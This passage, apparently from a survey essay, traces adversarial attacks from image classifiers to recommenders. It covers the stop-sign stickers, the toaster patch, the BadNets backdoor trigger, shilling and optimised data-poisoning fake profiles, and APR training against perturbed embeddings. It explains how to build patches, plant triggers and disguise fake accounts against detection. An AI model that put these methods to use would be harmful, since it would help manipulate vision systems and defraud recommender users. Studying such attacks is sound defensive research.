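*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks more broadly, on several commercial systems. Some attacks succeeded every time against particular functions, but overall success was much lower than the academic results had suggested. One likely reason is a common design that the paper calls spatial memorisation, in which the system keeps a recognised sign in memory until the car has passed it. An attacker trying to hide a stop sign would have to keep it hidden during the whole approach, because one correct reading would be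 enough for the system to register it, whereas faking a sign might need only one mistake. Lu and colleagues were therefore partly right that seeing a sign many times protects a car, but the protection depends on whether the attacker wants to hide a sign or fake one, and on how the car uses its readings.

### The toaster patch

Eykholt and colleagues made their stickers for one kind of object, while Brown and colleagues wanted a patch that an attacker could put into any scene without knowing what else would be there. In their best-known demonstration, the classifier VGG16 classified a table with a banana and a notebook on it as a banana with 97% confidence. After they put the printed patch on the table, VGG16 classified the scene as a toaster with 99% confidence.

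The calculation again averages over many situations, but this time the pictures show unrelated scenes. For a patch p and a target label ŷ, the program solves

maximise over p: average over x, l, t of log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t))

Here x is a random training picture, l a random location in it, and t a random rotation and change of size. The operator A transforms the patch and pastes it over that part of the picture. Because the background keeps changing, the program has to find a pattern that makes the network classify the picture as a toaster without relying on any particular scene. Brown and colleagues adapted this averaging from another group's work on 3D-printed objects, which included a turtle that a network classified as a rifle.

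"Adversarial Patch" describes a patch trained against five ImageNet networks together and tested on the same five. In a harder test, the researchers trained a patch on four networks and tried it on the fifth. For each patch size, they pasted the patch at random places in 400 test pictures. The trained patches did far better than a photo of a real toaster of the same size, but reliably fooling a network not used in training took a fairly large patch. A printed patch also had some effect on another company's phone app, though only when it filled a large part of the picture. The paper's instructions for printing a patch recommend keeping it within 20 degrees of upright.

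Brown and colleagues thought that the attack works because a classifier has to pick one label for a photo that may contain several things. It therefore learns to detect the most noticeable object, and the patch is more noticeable to the network than any real object. They expected that a detector, which labels objects separately, would report a toaster where the patch is and still report the banana. If so, a patch like this would be much less useful for hiding a stop sign than its effect on classifiers suggests.

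The patch drops the panda attack's main restriction, the limit on how much each pixel may change, and replaces a small region of the image entirely. Brown and colleagues argued that real attackers may not care about being noticed, since many systems run without a person checking each picture, and people who do see the patch might take it for art. They also made a version disguised as a tie-dye peace sign, which kept much of the patch's effect. They warned more broadly that defences built against small perturbations may not stop large local ones.

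*Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) treats both the stop-sign stickers and the toaster patch as patch attacks. It notes that Brown's toaster patch works at any position and on any picture, and that Eykholt's attack consists of several stickers placed on a sign.

### The Post-it note in BadNets

Gu and colleagues imagined a company that pays someone else to train its network, and a dishonest trainer who plants a hidden rule in it instead of calculating a pattern to fool the finished network. The trainer adds copies of training pictures with a small mark, the trigger, on the sign, and labels the marked stop signs as speed limits. The network learns to classify ordinary signs correctly and stop signs with the trigger as speed limits.

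The test used Faster R-CNN and 8,612 pictures of US traffic signs in three broad classes. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The tampered detectors classified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on unmarked signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for an untampered detector, so a buyer who checked only the average could easily miss the problem. The bomb version had a visible weakness, though, as it recognised only 76.3% of ordinary speed-limit signs, against 88.3% for the untampered detector.

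Gu and colleagues put a yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The tampered detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This was a single photo, but the Post-it has no special pattern that distance or printing could spoil. A detector trained without tampering still recognised 81.3% of stop signs with the yellow square on them. Gu and colleagues noted that adversarial stickers fool a network that hasn't been tampered with, whereas their attacker can choose almost any trigger.

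Of these attacks, BadNets most resembles what dishonest users had long been doing to recommenders, because both put false records into the training data. But the BadNets attacker controls the whole training process, while someone with a few hundred fake accounts can only add rows to the training data.

### What recommender researchers cited

Merra writes in the introduction to his 2021 thesis that interest in the security of machine learning grew after worrying real-world examples showed that "human-imperceptible" perturbations could easily fool the traffic-sign classifiers used in autonomous vehicles.

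This sounds like the stop-sign stickers, but he cites two earlier works. One, by Goodfellow and colleagues, introduced the panda and contains no experiment on traffic signs. The other is a 2016 magazine article by McDaniel, Papernot and Celik, *Machine learning in adversarial settings*, published a year before the stickers. His reference list includes Kurakin and colleagues but none of the three works from 2017. The word "imperceptible" suits the panda but hardly suits the stickers, so the sentence seems to combine the panda's invisible changes with the physical danger of the stickers.

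It is therefore hard to credit the stickers or the toaster patch with bringing adversarial examples to recommenders, although both appeared in 2017, when Merra says the interest began. The road-sign attacks probably helped make the subject seem urgent.

Borrowing from the panda attack also made practical sense. A seller uploads a product photo as a file, with no printer, moving camera or change of viewpoint in between, so the attack doesn't need to average over many views. A faint change to every pixel is also less likely to put off customers than a bright sticker. The seller would still have to allow for JPEG compression, which can undo such faint changes.

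## Fake user profiles, from hand-made to learned

Research on dishonest users of recommenders began more than ten years before the panda attack. The handbook chapter *Robust Collaborative Recommendation* (Burke, O'Mahony and Hurley, 2011) dates active work on the problem from 2002.

The introduction to *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (Lam and Riedl, 2004) describes two cases that had given researchers reason to worry. Sony Pictures admitted in June 2001 that it had promoted films with quotes from critics who didn't exist, and Amazon had found at least twice that people could abuse its recommenders. A shill is someone who praises a product while hiding a connection to the seller, and "shilling" became the usual name for attacks with fake user profiles.

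Michael O'Mahony and colleagues added fake users to a recommender and succeeded in promoting items ("push") and demoting them ("nuke"). To promote an item, they copied the profiles of real users and gave each copy a high rating for that item. This showed that the recommender was unstable, but an outsider would rarely have the records needed to copy real profiles, so later attackers had to invent them.

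### The parts of a fake profile

Suppose a bookshop shows every customer the books with the highest average ratings. One book has 20 ratings that average 2.5 out of 5. Its author opens ten accounts and gives the book a 5 from each, so its average becomes

(20 × 2.5 + 10 × 5) / 30 = 3.33

This trick doesn't work on a user-based nearest-neighbour recommender, which predicts a customer's rating from the ratings of people with similar tastes. An account that has rated only one book has no known tastes, so it is nobody's neighbour. *Attacks on collaborative recommender systems*, a set of lecture slides, likewise notes that the attacker needs profiles that will count as neighbours of many real users.

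The attacker therefore rates other items too. In this invented example, Carla hasn't read the target book, and the recommender has to predict her rating. Similarity is the correlation between two people's ratings of the books both have rated. It is 1 if their ratings rise and fall together and 0 if they are unrelated.

| | Book A | Book B | Book C | Target | Similarity to Carla |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
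| Carla | 5 | 3 | 1 | ? | |
| Dan, a real user | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fake user with one rating | | | | 5 | none |
| Fake user with four ratings | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

The recommender starts from Carla's average rating, 3, and adjusts it by how far each neighbour rated the target above or below that neighbour's own average. Dan's average is 2.5 and he gave the target a 1, so on his evidence alone the prediction is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. The second fake user rated the target 1.5 above its average and counts twice as much as Dan. With both as neighbours, the prediction is

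3 + (0.5 × (−1.5) + 1 × 1.5) / (0.5 + 1) = 3.5

The attacker never saw Carla's ratings. The numbers 4, 3 and 2 are the three books' average ratings, and Carla's tastes are close to average.

Researchers now divide a fake profile into up to four parts. The target item gets the highest possible rating in a push attack and the lowest in a nuke attack. Selected items, such as bestsellers, are ones the attacker picks for a reason. Filler items, like books A, B and C, make the account look like a real customer's. The attacker leaves all other items unrated.

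In 2005, Mobasher, Burke and colleagues compared several kinds of push attack in *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*. The main ones differ in how they fill in the parts of a fake profile and in what the attacker has to know.

| Attack | Selected items | Filler ratings | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Random values around the average of all ratings | One overall average |
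| Average | None | Values around each item's own average | An average for every filler item |
| Bandwagon | Popular items, rated as high as possible | As in the random attack | Which items are popular |
| Segment | Items that one group of users likes, rated as high as possible | The lowest possible rating worked best | The tastes of that group |

The bandwagon attack exploits the large share of all ratings that go to a few bestsellers. A fake user who rates *The Da Vinci Code* highly shares that preference with many real users, and the attacker can find out which books are popular without any data from the site. Against user-based recommenders, this attack did about as well as the average attack.

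### An experiment with 100 fake users

Lam and Riedl tested the random and average attacks on data from MovieLens, a film recommender run by their research group. The data contained 999,799 ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users. They chose 22 target films, ranging from a future release with no ratings to one with 2,654, and added 25, 50 or 100 fake users.

Their recommender had a safeguard against neighbours who had rated only a few of the same films. If two users had both rated n films and n was below 50, it multiplied their similarity by n/50, and it ignored similarities below 0.1. A perfect correlation over three films would become 0.06 and be ignored. To get round this, each fake user rated every film in the system.

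They attacked two kinds of recommender. The user-based kind works as in Carla's example. The item-based kind looks for films with similar patterns of ratings, then predicts from the customer's own ratings of those films. These are the results of the push attacks with 100 fake users:

| Recommender | Attack | Rise in target's predicted rating | Increase in top-40 appearances |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-based | Random | 0.83 | 1,649% |
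| User-based | Average | 1.30 | 1,918% |
| Item-based | Random | 0.07 | 229% |
| Item-based | Average | 0.47 | 117% |

Before the attack, a user's top 40 in the user-based recommender contained an average of 0.57 of the 22 target films. After the average attack, which needed only one fake account for every 75 real ones, it contained about 11. Even 25 fake users, a third of one percent of the total, raised the predicted ratings by 1.03 points.

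The attacks affected the item-based recommender much less. Its lists contained 0.24 target films on average before the attacks and still fewer than one after the strongest push attack. The random attack barely changed its predicted ratings but got more target films into the top 40 than the average attack did, so a change in predicted ratings is a poor guide to what users will see. When 100 random users gave the target films the lowest rating, the attack backfired and the item-based recommender showed those films more often. Lam and Riedl couldn't explain why.

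Mobasher and colleagues designed the segment attack to work against item-based recommenders, which operators had been advised to use as a defence. Fake users can't change real people's ratings, but they can make two films look similar by rating both highly. An attacker who wants to reach horror fans therefore gives top marks to the target film and to well-known horror films.

The test used a smaller MovieLens dataset with 943 users and 1,682 films. The target segment was users who had rated at least three of *Alien*, *Psycho*, *The Shining*, *Jaws* and *The Birds* 4 or 5. The attack had some effect on all users but a much larger one on this group, where it also worked better than the average attack. It worked less well on groups who liked only one or two of the five films. Someone promoting a children's fantasy book would presumably care most about reaching people who like similar books,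 such as *Harry Potter* fans.

O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre had earlier relied on statistics about a site's ratings, but in *Recommender Systems* (2005) they found that attacks could still succeed when the attacker knew very little about those statistics. In *Attacking Recommender Systems* (2007), they compared what an attacker gains with the cost of inserting the ratings. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering* concludes that nearest-neighbour methods can be highly vulnerable to manipulation, while a class of linear methods is relatively robust.

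### Detecting the fake users

An operator who watches only overall accuracy could easily miss an attack. In Lam and Riedl's experiment, the average gap between predicted and actual ratings never grew by more than 0.023 points on the five-point scale, because the attack concentrated its effect on a few films. But the fake users would have been easy to find by the number of films they rated, since hardly any real person rates 3,404. Lam and Riedl had also searched MovieLens for real attacks, after a long-standing user became convinced that people were shilling new releases, and found no evidence of any.

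Detectors therefore looked at the accounts themselves. An article from *The Economist*, reproduced in the blog post *the economist on collaborative filtering* (2005), described a suspicious pattern in which dozens of accounts opened on the same day all give high scores to a bestseller and a new book. This is close to a bandwagon attack. The system in the article corrected users' scores for estimated honesty before computing recommendations and offered honest users rewards such as discounts. It wasn't ready for commercial use, partly because its assumptions about how people's ratings are distributed might not hold.

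Other researchers, including Su, Zeng and Chen in *Finding Group Shilling in Recommendation System*, looked for groups of accounts acting together. Most real systems have no list of known attackers to train a detector on. In *Unsupervised Retrieval of Attack Profiles in Collaborative Recommender Systems*, Bryan, O'Mahony and Cunningham (2008) proposed a method that doesn't need one.

Hand-made profiles built from the same recipe tend to resemble each other, and sometimes form a visible cluster among the real users, which makes them easier to detect. A better attack would have to choose ratings that have a large effect on the target item but still look ordinary, which is hard to do by hand.

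### Computing the fake ratings

In 2016, Li and colleagues treated the choice of fake users' ratings as an optimisation problem, assuming an attacker who knows the whole recommender. They argued that older methods ignored the particular algorithm under attack, and so could make a recommender look safer than it is.

Let M be the table of real ratings and M̃ the table of fake ones. The recommender trains on both and ends up with embeddings Θ(M̃; M), from which it predicts the ratings of real users. The attacker wants

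the M̃ that maximises R(predictions from Θ(M̃; M))

Here R measures how well the attack achieves its aim, for instance the total predicted rating of one film. The attacker may also subtract a penalty for changing other predictions, to raise the film's ratings while leaving what the paper calls a "light trace".

To improve a fake rating, the attacker needs to know how changing it would change R. An image attacker can get the corresponding slope directly from the finished network. But a fake rating affects predictions only through training, a long calculation with no simple formula for its result. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by using a condition that the trained embeddings must satisfy.

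When training has finished, the slope of the training loss is zero, because otherwise a small adjustment would still reduce it. For the embedding v_j of item j in matrix factorisation, this gives

λv_j = Σ (M_ij − u_i · v_j) u_i

The sum runs over all users, real and fake, who rated the item. M_ij is user i's rating, u_i is that user's embedding and λ sets the penalty on large values. The equation is one of the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a standard set of requirements for the solution of an optimisation problem.

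If each embedding is a single number, we can solve the equation by hand:

v = Σ M_i u_i / (λ + Σ u_i²)

Suppose three real users with u = 1 rate a film −1 on a scale from −2 to 2, and λ is 1. Then v = −3 / (1 + 3) = −0.75, and the predicted rating for another user with u = 1 is also −0.75. If the attacker adds a fake user with u = 1 who rates the film 2, v becomes (−3 + 2) / (1 + 4) = −0.2, and the prediction rises to −0.2. Each extra point on the fake rating adds 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2 to v, which is the slope the attacker wanted.

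This calculation is approximate because it treats the users' embeddings as fixed. A fake rating actually changes the film's embedding, which changes the embeddings of users who rated the film, and those changes affect other films.

The full attack starts with random fake ratings. It trains the recommender, computes the gradient of R with respect to the fake ratings, moves each one in the direction that raises R, sets any rating outside the allowed range to the nearest limit, and trains again. The gradient is useful for adjusting ratings but less helpful for choosing which films to rate, so this version picks them at random.

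That choice makes the fake users detectable because real people tend to watch popular films, and a statistical test could distinguish the attacker's choices from theirs (p < 0.05). In a second version, each fake rating starts from a value based on the average and spread of real users' ratings for that film. The attack then balances R against staying close to ordinary ratings, adding random noise at each step. At the end, each fake user keeps only the ratings furthest from zero. The same test no longer distinguished these users from real ones (p > 0.7). Other tests might still detect them, and Li and colleagues suggested that defenders might look for unusual correlations between a user's ratings.

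They tried both versions on MovieLens data with 20 million ratings by 138,000 users. The first version damaged predictions the most, the disguised version slightly less, and both did more damage than random ratings of random films. They also attacked a different matrix-completion algorithm, but only on 1,000 users and 1,700 films because the attack required so much computation.

### Poisoning research as the source

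This attack looks a lot like the iterative attack on image classifiers, which also takes repeated steps along a gradient and pulls the result back within a limit. The similarity might suggest that recommender researchers copied it.

Li and colleagues credit their central technique to a 2012 paper by Biggio, Nelson and Laskov on poisoning support vector machines. A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary that leaves the widest possible gap between them. An attacker who adds a training example can use the KKT conditions to estimate how moving that example will move the boundary. Other researchers then applied similar techniques to regression, to models that find topics in documents and to models that predict a series from its past values. Li and colleagues extended this work to matrix factorisation.

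The optimised fake profile appears to have come from security research on training data rather than from work on image networks. The 23 works in the reference list include the 2004 study of spam filters by Dalvi and colleagues and earlier papers on hand-made fake profiles. None is about adversarial examples for image networks, although Szegedy and colleagues had published theirs more than two years before. Biggio does connect the two lines of research, since he also led the 2013 work on evading classifiers with gradients.

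Later poisoning papers still linked their work to the older research on fake profiles. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems* (2019) uses "data poisoning" and "shilling" as synonyms and counts the random and average attacks among earlier poisoning methods. It computes optimal fake ratings for the nearest-neighbour recommenders those attacks were designed to target.

Fang, Gong and Liu returned to matrix factorisation in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (2020). They describe their attack as the first on matrix-factorisation recommenders that produce ranked lists, whereas Li and colleagues had measured predicted ratings. Their method first estimates which users most influence the recommendations for the target item. They also cite the support-vector-machine paper.

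### Generated profiles and unknown recommenders

In *Adversarial attacks on an oblivious recommender* (2019), Christakopoulou and Banerjee used a generative adversarial network (GAN) to make fake user profiles. A GAN trains two networks against each other. The generator makes artificial examples, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. If training goes well, the generator ends up producing examples that look real, which makes GANs useful for creating fake profiles.

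Goodfellow and colleagues introduced both GANs and the panda attack, which fools a trained classifier, in 2014. Despite the similar name, a GAN is a method for generating realistic data, not an adversarial example. Using a GAN to disguise fake users therefore borrows from research on generating data.

Tang, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, raised two objections to this attack and the earlier computed ones. First, Christakopoulou and Banerjee had only estimated the gradient, and the others had calculated it incompletely. Second, all of them had tested their attacks on the same model they used to plan them, which a real attacker usually can't do.

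The objection about gradients concerns how Li and colleagues cut short the chain of effects from a fake rating to the embeddings. Tang and colleagues followed the chain by saving the model's parameters at every training step and working backwards through the steps, a technique called unrolling. Unrolling captures how a fake rating changes all the embeddings, but memory and computing time grow with the number of steps.

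One experiment used a small artificial dataset with 900 real users, 100 fake ones and 300 items. When the attacker worked back through all 100 training steps, the target item entered the top ten for 56.8% of real users. Using only the last five steps reduced this to 36.8%, about two thirds of the full effect, for a small part of the computation.

For a more realistic test, Tang and colleagues used data from Gowalla, the network where people record the places they visit. After they removed users and places with few visits, the data covered about 13,100 users and 14,000 places. They added 131 fake users, equal to 1% of the real users, and tried to promote five places at once. They planned the attack using a matrix-factorisation model, working back through the last 10% of its training steps, and then trained other recommenders on the same poisoned data. The table shows how many real users had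 at least one of the five places in their top 50 recommendations.

| Recommender under attack | Popular places, before → after | Unpopular places, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation (used for planning) | 10.14% → 14.05% | 0.05% → 1.83% |
| NCF, a neural network | 11.77% → 12.54% | 0.18% → 1.75% |
| Mult-VAE, a different neural network | 9.57% → 16.82% | 0.25% → 1.14% |
| Item-based neighbours | 14.98% → 25.54% | 0.69% → 1.94% |

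"Popular" here means the 5% of places with the most visits, and "unpopular" means the less visited half. For popular places, the attack worked better on two of the other recommenders than on the one it was planned on, but it had almost no effect on NCF. Fake profiles can therefore transfer between recommenders, as Szegedy and colleagues had seen adversarial examples do between image networks, though an attacker couldn't count on a large effect. The result for item-based neighbours is also worrying for anyone who had followed Lam and Riedl's advice.

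The evidence that more accurate gradients help is more mixed. The attack above usually transferred much better than the older kind of attack on matrix factorisation. But when Tang and colleagues planned an attack on a neural network, working back through the training steps did not help in most cases. A more accurate gradient makes an attack better suited to the model it was computed for, which may differ from the model being attacked.

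They concluded that unpopular items are harder to promote, whereas Lam and Riedl had warned that new and obscure films were especially vulnerable. Part of the disagreement comes from how success is measured. On the matrix-factorisation model, popular places gained 3.9 percentage points and unpopular places only 1.8, but the unpopular places appeared in more than 30 times as many lists as before. Lam and Riedl's warning also applied mainly to user-based recommenders, which the later study didn't test. A seller with an unknown product might well think it worth creating 131 accounts to reach 1.8% of all users.

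The computed profiles were not completely hidden either. Their mix of popular and unpopular places looked almost the same as that of real users, and they didn't form a cluster among the matrix-factorisation model's embeddings, but they looked suspicious among Mult-VAE's. A defender could therefore look for clusters in the embeddings of several models and investigate the neighbours of any account already known to be fake.

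Unlike Li and colleagues, Tang and colleagues name the image attacks as part of their motive. In their introduction, they cite Goodfellow and colleagues' panda paper and Kurakin and colleagues' printed photographs, and note that very few researchers had applied such methods to recommenders. But images are only one of their four examples, along with web search, crowdsourcing and social networks. They say they didn't copy the timing of the image attacks, which change the input after training, because doing that to a recommender would require breaking into real users' accounts, which they consider an ordinary cybersecurity problem.

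### Attackers who know less

By 2024, several surveys had covered these attacks. *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems* (2024) lists attacks on recommenders that predict a user's next choice from a sequence of earlier ones, and on recommenders that use knowledge graphs, which are networks of facts about items. One of the attacks on knowledge-graph recommenders uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The survey also lists a defence called "adversarial poisoning training", so adversarial training had by then reached this older line of work too.

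*Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (2024) covers a similar range, from Lam and Riedl's hand-made profiles to attacks on federated recommenders, which train across many users' devices without collecting the data in one place. It also includes work on detecting fake clicks at the scale of a large online shop. Clicks are harder to judge than ratings because a click doesn't express an opinion that could look unusual.

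Over time, these attacks have required less knowledge of the recommender. Li and colleagues assumed an attacker with access to the model and all its data, Tang and colleagues assumed access to only the data, and *IndirectAD* (2025) assumes access to only part of the data.

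## Perturbed embeddings, the first borrowing from vision

An attacker with fake accounts can change a recommender only through its training data. In 2018, He and colleagues directly changed the embeddings of a trained recommender, using a calculation adapted from the panda attack. They then trained the model to withstand such changes, a method they called Adversarial Personalized Ranking (APR). They wanted to make recommendations more accurate, rather than to stop cheating as the researchers who studied fake profiles did.

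Each input to BPR is a triple (u, i, j) of identification numbers for a user, an item the user chose and an item the user did not choose. Identification numbers can't be changed slightly the way pixel values can, so the researchers perturbed the embeddings instead.

### The same problem with words

Researchers working on text had already met this obstacle, among them Goodfellow, who had led the work on the panda. A text classifier receives each word as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 at the word's position and 0 everywhere else. Adding 0.01 to every entry doesn't produce a slightly different word. In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) avoided this problem by perturbing the word embeddings, which the network looks up first.

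For a text whose embeddings are s and whose correct label is y, they computed the perturbation

r = −ε g / ‖g‖₂, where g = ∇ₛ log p(y | s)

Here g is the direction in which the probability of the correct label rises fastest. The minus sign reverses it, and dividing by the length of g makes the perturbation ε long.

They tested the method by training the network to classify IMDB film reviews by sentiment. Their baseline mislabelled 7.39% of the test reviews. A variant called virtual adversarial training trains the network only to keep its prediction unchanged under the perturbation, so the network can also learn from unlabelled reviews. This variant reduced the error to 5.91%, about 370 fewer mistakes on 25,000 reviews. Every version of adversarial training also did better than every version with random noise.

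Miyato and colleagues offered their method only as a regulariser. They said it was not a defence, because a perturbed embedding corresponds to no word and an attacker presumably can't reach the embedding layer.

He and colleagues cite this work among the research that inspired them and as an example of using the fast gradient method in training, but they don't mention that it had already solved the problem of discrete inputs. They describe the field as mostly concerned with image classification. Yet their formula for the perturbation is essentially the same as the one in the earlier work, and both papers describe the benefit as "stabilizing the classification function". So although the 2018 paper opens with the panda example, the idea probably reached recommenders partly through research on text.

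### Computing the perturbation

Let Θ̂ be the embeddings of a trained recommender. He and colleagues looked for the change Δ that raises the BPR loss the most:

Δ_adv = the Δ with ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε that maximises L_BPR(Θ̂ + Δ)

No formula gives the exact answer, so they used the same shortcut as FGSM and treated the loss as a straight slope around the current embeddings:

L_BPR(Θ̂ + Δ) ≈ L_BPR(Θ̂) + Δ · Γ

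Γ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings. FGSM limits each pixel value separately, so it moves every value by the full ε. He and colleagues instead limited the length of the change to each embedding, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Among all changes of a given length, the one that points the same way as Γ makes Δ · Γ largest. The solution for each embedding is therefore

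Δ_adv = ε Γ / ‖Γ‖

Numbers with steep slopes now move further than numbers with shallow ones.

For a single triple, item i leads item j by p_u · (q_i − q_j). To reduce this lead fastest, the attack moves q_i opposite to p_u, q_j along p_u, and p_u opposite to q_i − q_j.

Take p_u = (1, 0.5), q_i = (0.8, 0.2) and q_j = (0.6, 0.4). The scores are 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.90 for i and 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.80 for j, so i leads by 0.10. The length of p_u is √(1² + 0.5²) = 1.118. Moving q_i by 0.1 in its worst direction lowers i's score by 0.1 × 1.118, or about 0.11, and moving q_j raises j's score by the same amount. The lead becomes

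0.10 − 2 × 0.1118 = −0.12

Item i now trails by 0.12. If the user's embedding also moves by 0.1, as it does in APR, i trails by about 0.15.

A random change of the same length does much less because most of it points in directions that don't affect this comparison. In the 64-dimensional embeddings that He and colleagues used, only about an eighth of a random change's length typically lies along any one direction, and that part is as likely to increase the lead as to reduce it.

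### The effect on ranked lists

A person can look at an altered photo of a panda and confirm that the change is small. Nobody can inspect an embedding this way, so it isn't obvious what counts as a small perturbation. Xiangnan He and colleagues considered a model fragile if calculated changes to its embeddings did much more damage than random noise of the same size.

In a matrix factorisation model trained with BPR on the Gowalla data, adding random noise to the embeddings at ε = 0.4 reduced nDCG by 1.6%, while an adversarial perturbation of the same size reduced it by 21.2%.

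With ε = 1, nDCG fell by 55.4%, but the share of training comparisons that the model got right fell by only 5.1%. On data from the image-sharing site Pinterest, with ε = 2, they fell by 57.8% and 10.1%. Some gap is expected, because a few flipped comparisons can push an item a long way down a list. But part of the gap may arise because the researchers measured nDCG on withheld items and accuracy on the comparisons used in training.

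He and colleagues concluded that BPR had produced an overly complicated model that fitted its training data too closely and would generalise badly. The experiment alone doesn't prove this, because a model could be sensitive to changes in its parameters and still recommend well when they stay fixed. The better test was whether removing the sensitivity would improve the recommendations.

### Training against the perturbation

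APR adds the loss under perturbation to the ordinary loss:

L_APR(Θ) = L_BPR(Θ) + λ L_BPR(Θ + Δ_adv)

The number λ sets the weight of the second term. Since Δ_adv is the change that makes this term as large as possible, the whole procedure is a minimax problem:

min over Θ of max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε of [L_BPR(Θ) + λ L_BPR(Θ + Δ)]

It has almost the same form as adversarial training for image classifiers, except that Δ changes the model's parameters and leaves the input alone. The training program works as follows:

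1. Train the recommender with BPR until it has almost stopped improving.
2. Draw a random triple (u, i, j).
3. Compute the perturbations for its three embeddings and hold them fixed.
4. Adjust the embeddings to reduce both parts of the loss.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until results on a separate set of withheld items stop improving.

The second term matters most for comparisons that BPR already gets right. The strength of BPR's adjustment for a triple depends on 1 − σ(lead), which is close to zero when the lead is large. In the earlier example, Ana's war film led the comedy by 4, so this factor was 0.018. A perturbation with ε = 0.5 would cut that lead to about 1.2 and raise the factor to 0.23, about 13 times as much. APR therefore keeps learning from triples that BPR has almost stopped learning from. He and colleagues start APR only after BPR training because they think the perturbations help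 only once the model has begun to overfit.

### More accurate recommendations

The main experiment used Gowalla, Pinterest and Yelp, a site where people review businesses, with one withheld item per user. These are the results for lists of 100 items:

| Dataset | Hit ratio, BPR → APR | nDCG, BPR → APR |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.1721 → 0.1885 | 0.0420 → 0.0465 |
| Pinterest | 0.3403 → 0.3595 | 0.0886 → 0.0938 |
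| Gowalla | 0.5072 → 0.5763 | 0.1878 → 0.2212 |

The average relative gain was 11.2% across the three datasets, both measures, and lists of 50 and 100 items. In absolute terms, APR found the withheld item for an extra 1.6% of users on Yelp.

Longer training doesn't explain APR's improvement. After 1,000 passes through the data, He and colleagues continued training one copy of the model with BPR and another with APR. The BPR copy improved little. The APR copy also beat NeuMF, a more complex neural recommender, by 2.9% on average.

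APR helped less when the embeddings were short. This fits the idea that APR prevents overfitting, since a smaller model has less capacity to memorise its data. Matrix factorisation trained with APR and 32 numbers per embedding did better on all three datasets than the same model trained with BPR and 64 numbers per embedding. A perturbation budget of about 0.5 worked best, while budgets below 0.1 made little difference and budgets well above 1 ruined the training.

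APR also made the models far less sensitive to the kind of perturbation used in training. The table shows how much nDCG fell:

| Dataset | ε = 0.5, BPR | ε = 0.5, APR | ε = 2, BPR | ε = 2, APR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 22.1% | 4.7% | 63.8% | 31.0% |
| Pinterest | 9.5% | 2.6% | 55.7% | 23.4% |
| Gowalla | 26.3% | 2.9% | 78.0% | 29.2% |

These figures may overstate the improvement. If every embedding doubles in length, every score quadruples and every ranked list stays the same, but a perturbation of fixed size becomes half as large relative to the embeddings. Goodfellow and colleagues had encountered this problem with the internal layers of image networks, and Miyato and colleagues prevented it by rescaling the word embeddings to a standard spread. APR does no such rescaling, and He and colleagues found that it did make the embeddings larger. As they pointed out, growth alone can't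 improve recommendations, so the gains in accuracy need another explanation. But some of the resistance to perturbation could come from the larger embeddings.

To He and colleagues, APR's resistance to perturbed embeddings mattered mainly as a sign of good generalisation. They noted that recommender researchers normally use "robustness" to mean resistance to fake profiles, but they called that research "orthogonal" to their own and did not test APR against fake users.

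### Who could change the embeddings?

An outsider can't edit a company's embeddings, so the perturbation is a worst-case test rather than a realistic attack. *Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations on Recommender Systems Embeddings* (Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues, 2020) suggests that a harmful change might still occur without an attacker, when a company updates the model to add new users or products.

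An ordinary update, however, is unlikely to move every embedding in its worst direction. It might be more like random noise, which reduced nDCG by only 1.6% in the Gowalla experiment. The damage from the calculated perturbation is closer to an upper limit for a change of that size.

A single FGSM-style step was a weak choice even as an upper limit. Vision researchers had been using repeated steps since 2016, but Anelli and colleagues found that almost all the recommender papers they reviewed used the single-step attack. They adapted the iterative attack to embeddings and also tested a version that starts from a random point, which often works better on image classifiers but made no clear difference for recommenders.

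The tests used film ratings from MovieLens and listening records from Last.fm. On the Last.fm data, the BPR model started with an nDCG of 0.203 for lists of ten. One step with ε = 0.5 reduced it to 0.122, and 25 smaller steps reduced it to 0.008, about as bad as recommending at random. The model trained with APR started at 0.242 and dropped to 0.215 after one step. Under the multi-step attacks, its nDCG averaged about 0.10 over the different numbers of steps, less than half its starting value. The defence was much weaker than the single-step tests had suggested, but the model still did far better than random recommendations.

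Anelli and colleagues also report that the iterative attack with ε = 0.1 did as much damage as the single step with ε = 0.5. They interpret this as the same effect for a fifth of the budget. Their formulas suggest a less impressive explanation, because the two attacks measure the budget differently. The single step changes each embedding by a total length of ε. The iterative attack takes steps of length ε/4, and its only overall limit is that none of the embedding's 64 numbers may change by more than ε. With ε = 0.1, 25 steps can therefore move an embedding by up to

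25 × 0.1 / 4 = 0.625

This is further than the single step of 0.5. In vision, FGSM and its iterative form both limit the change in each pixel value to the same ε, so this problem doesn't arise. Repeated steps may well find more damaging directions for recommenders too, but some of the extra damage probably comes from larger perturbations.

In the same experiments, Anelli and colleagues removed users and films with few ratings, which left a denser table. The random-start attack cut the BPR model's nDCG by 43.8% when about 5% of the cells contained ratings, and by 28.9% when about 14% did. Density had much less effect on the model trained with APR. Commercial recommenders usually have very sparse data, so tests on dense film ratings may make BPR look more robust than it would be in practice.

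### More popular items in every list

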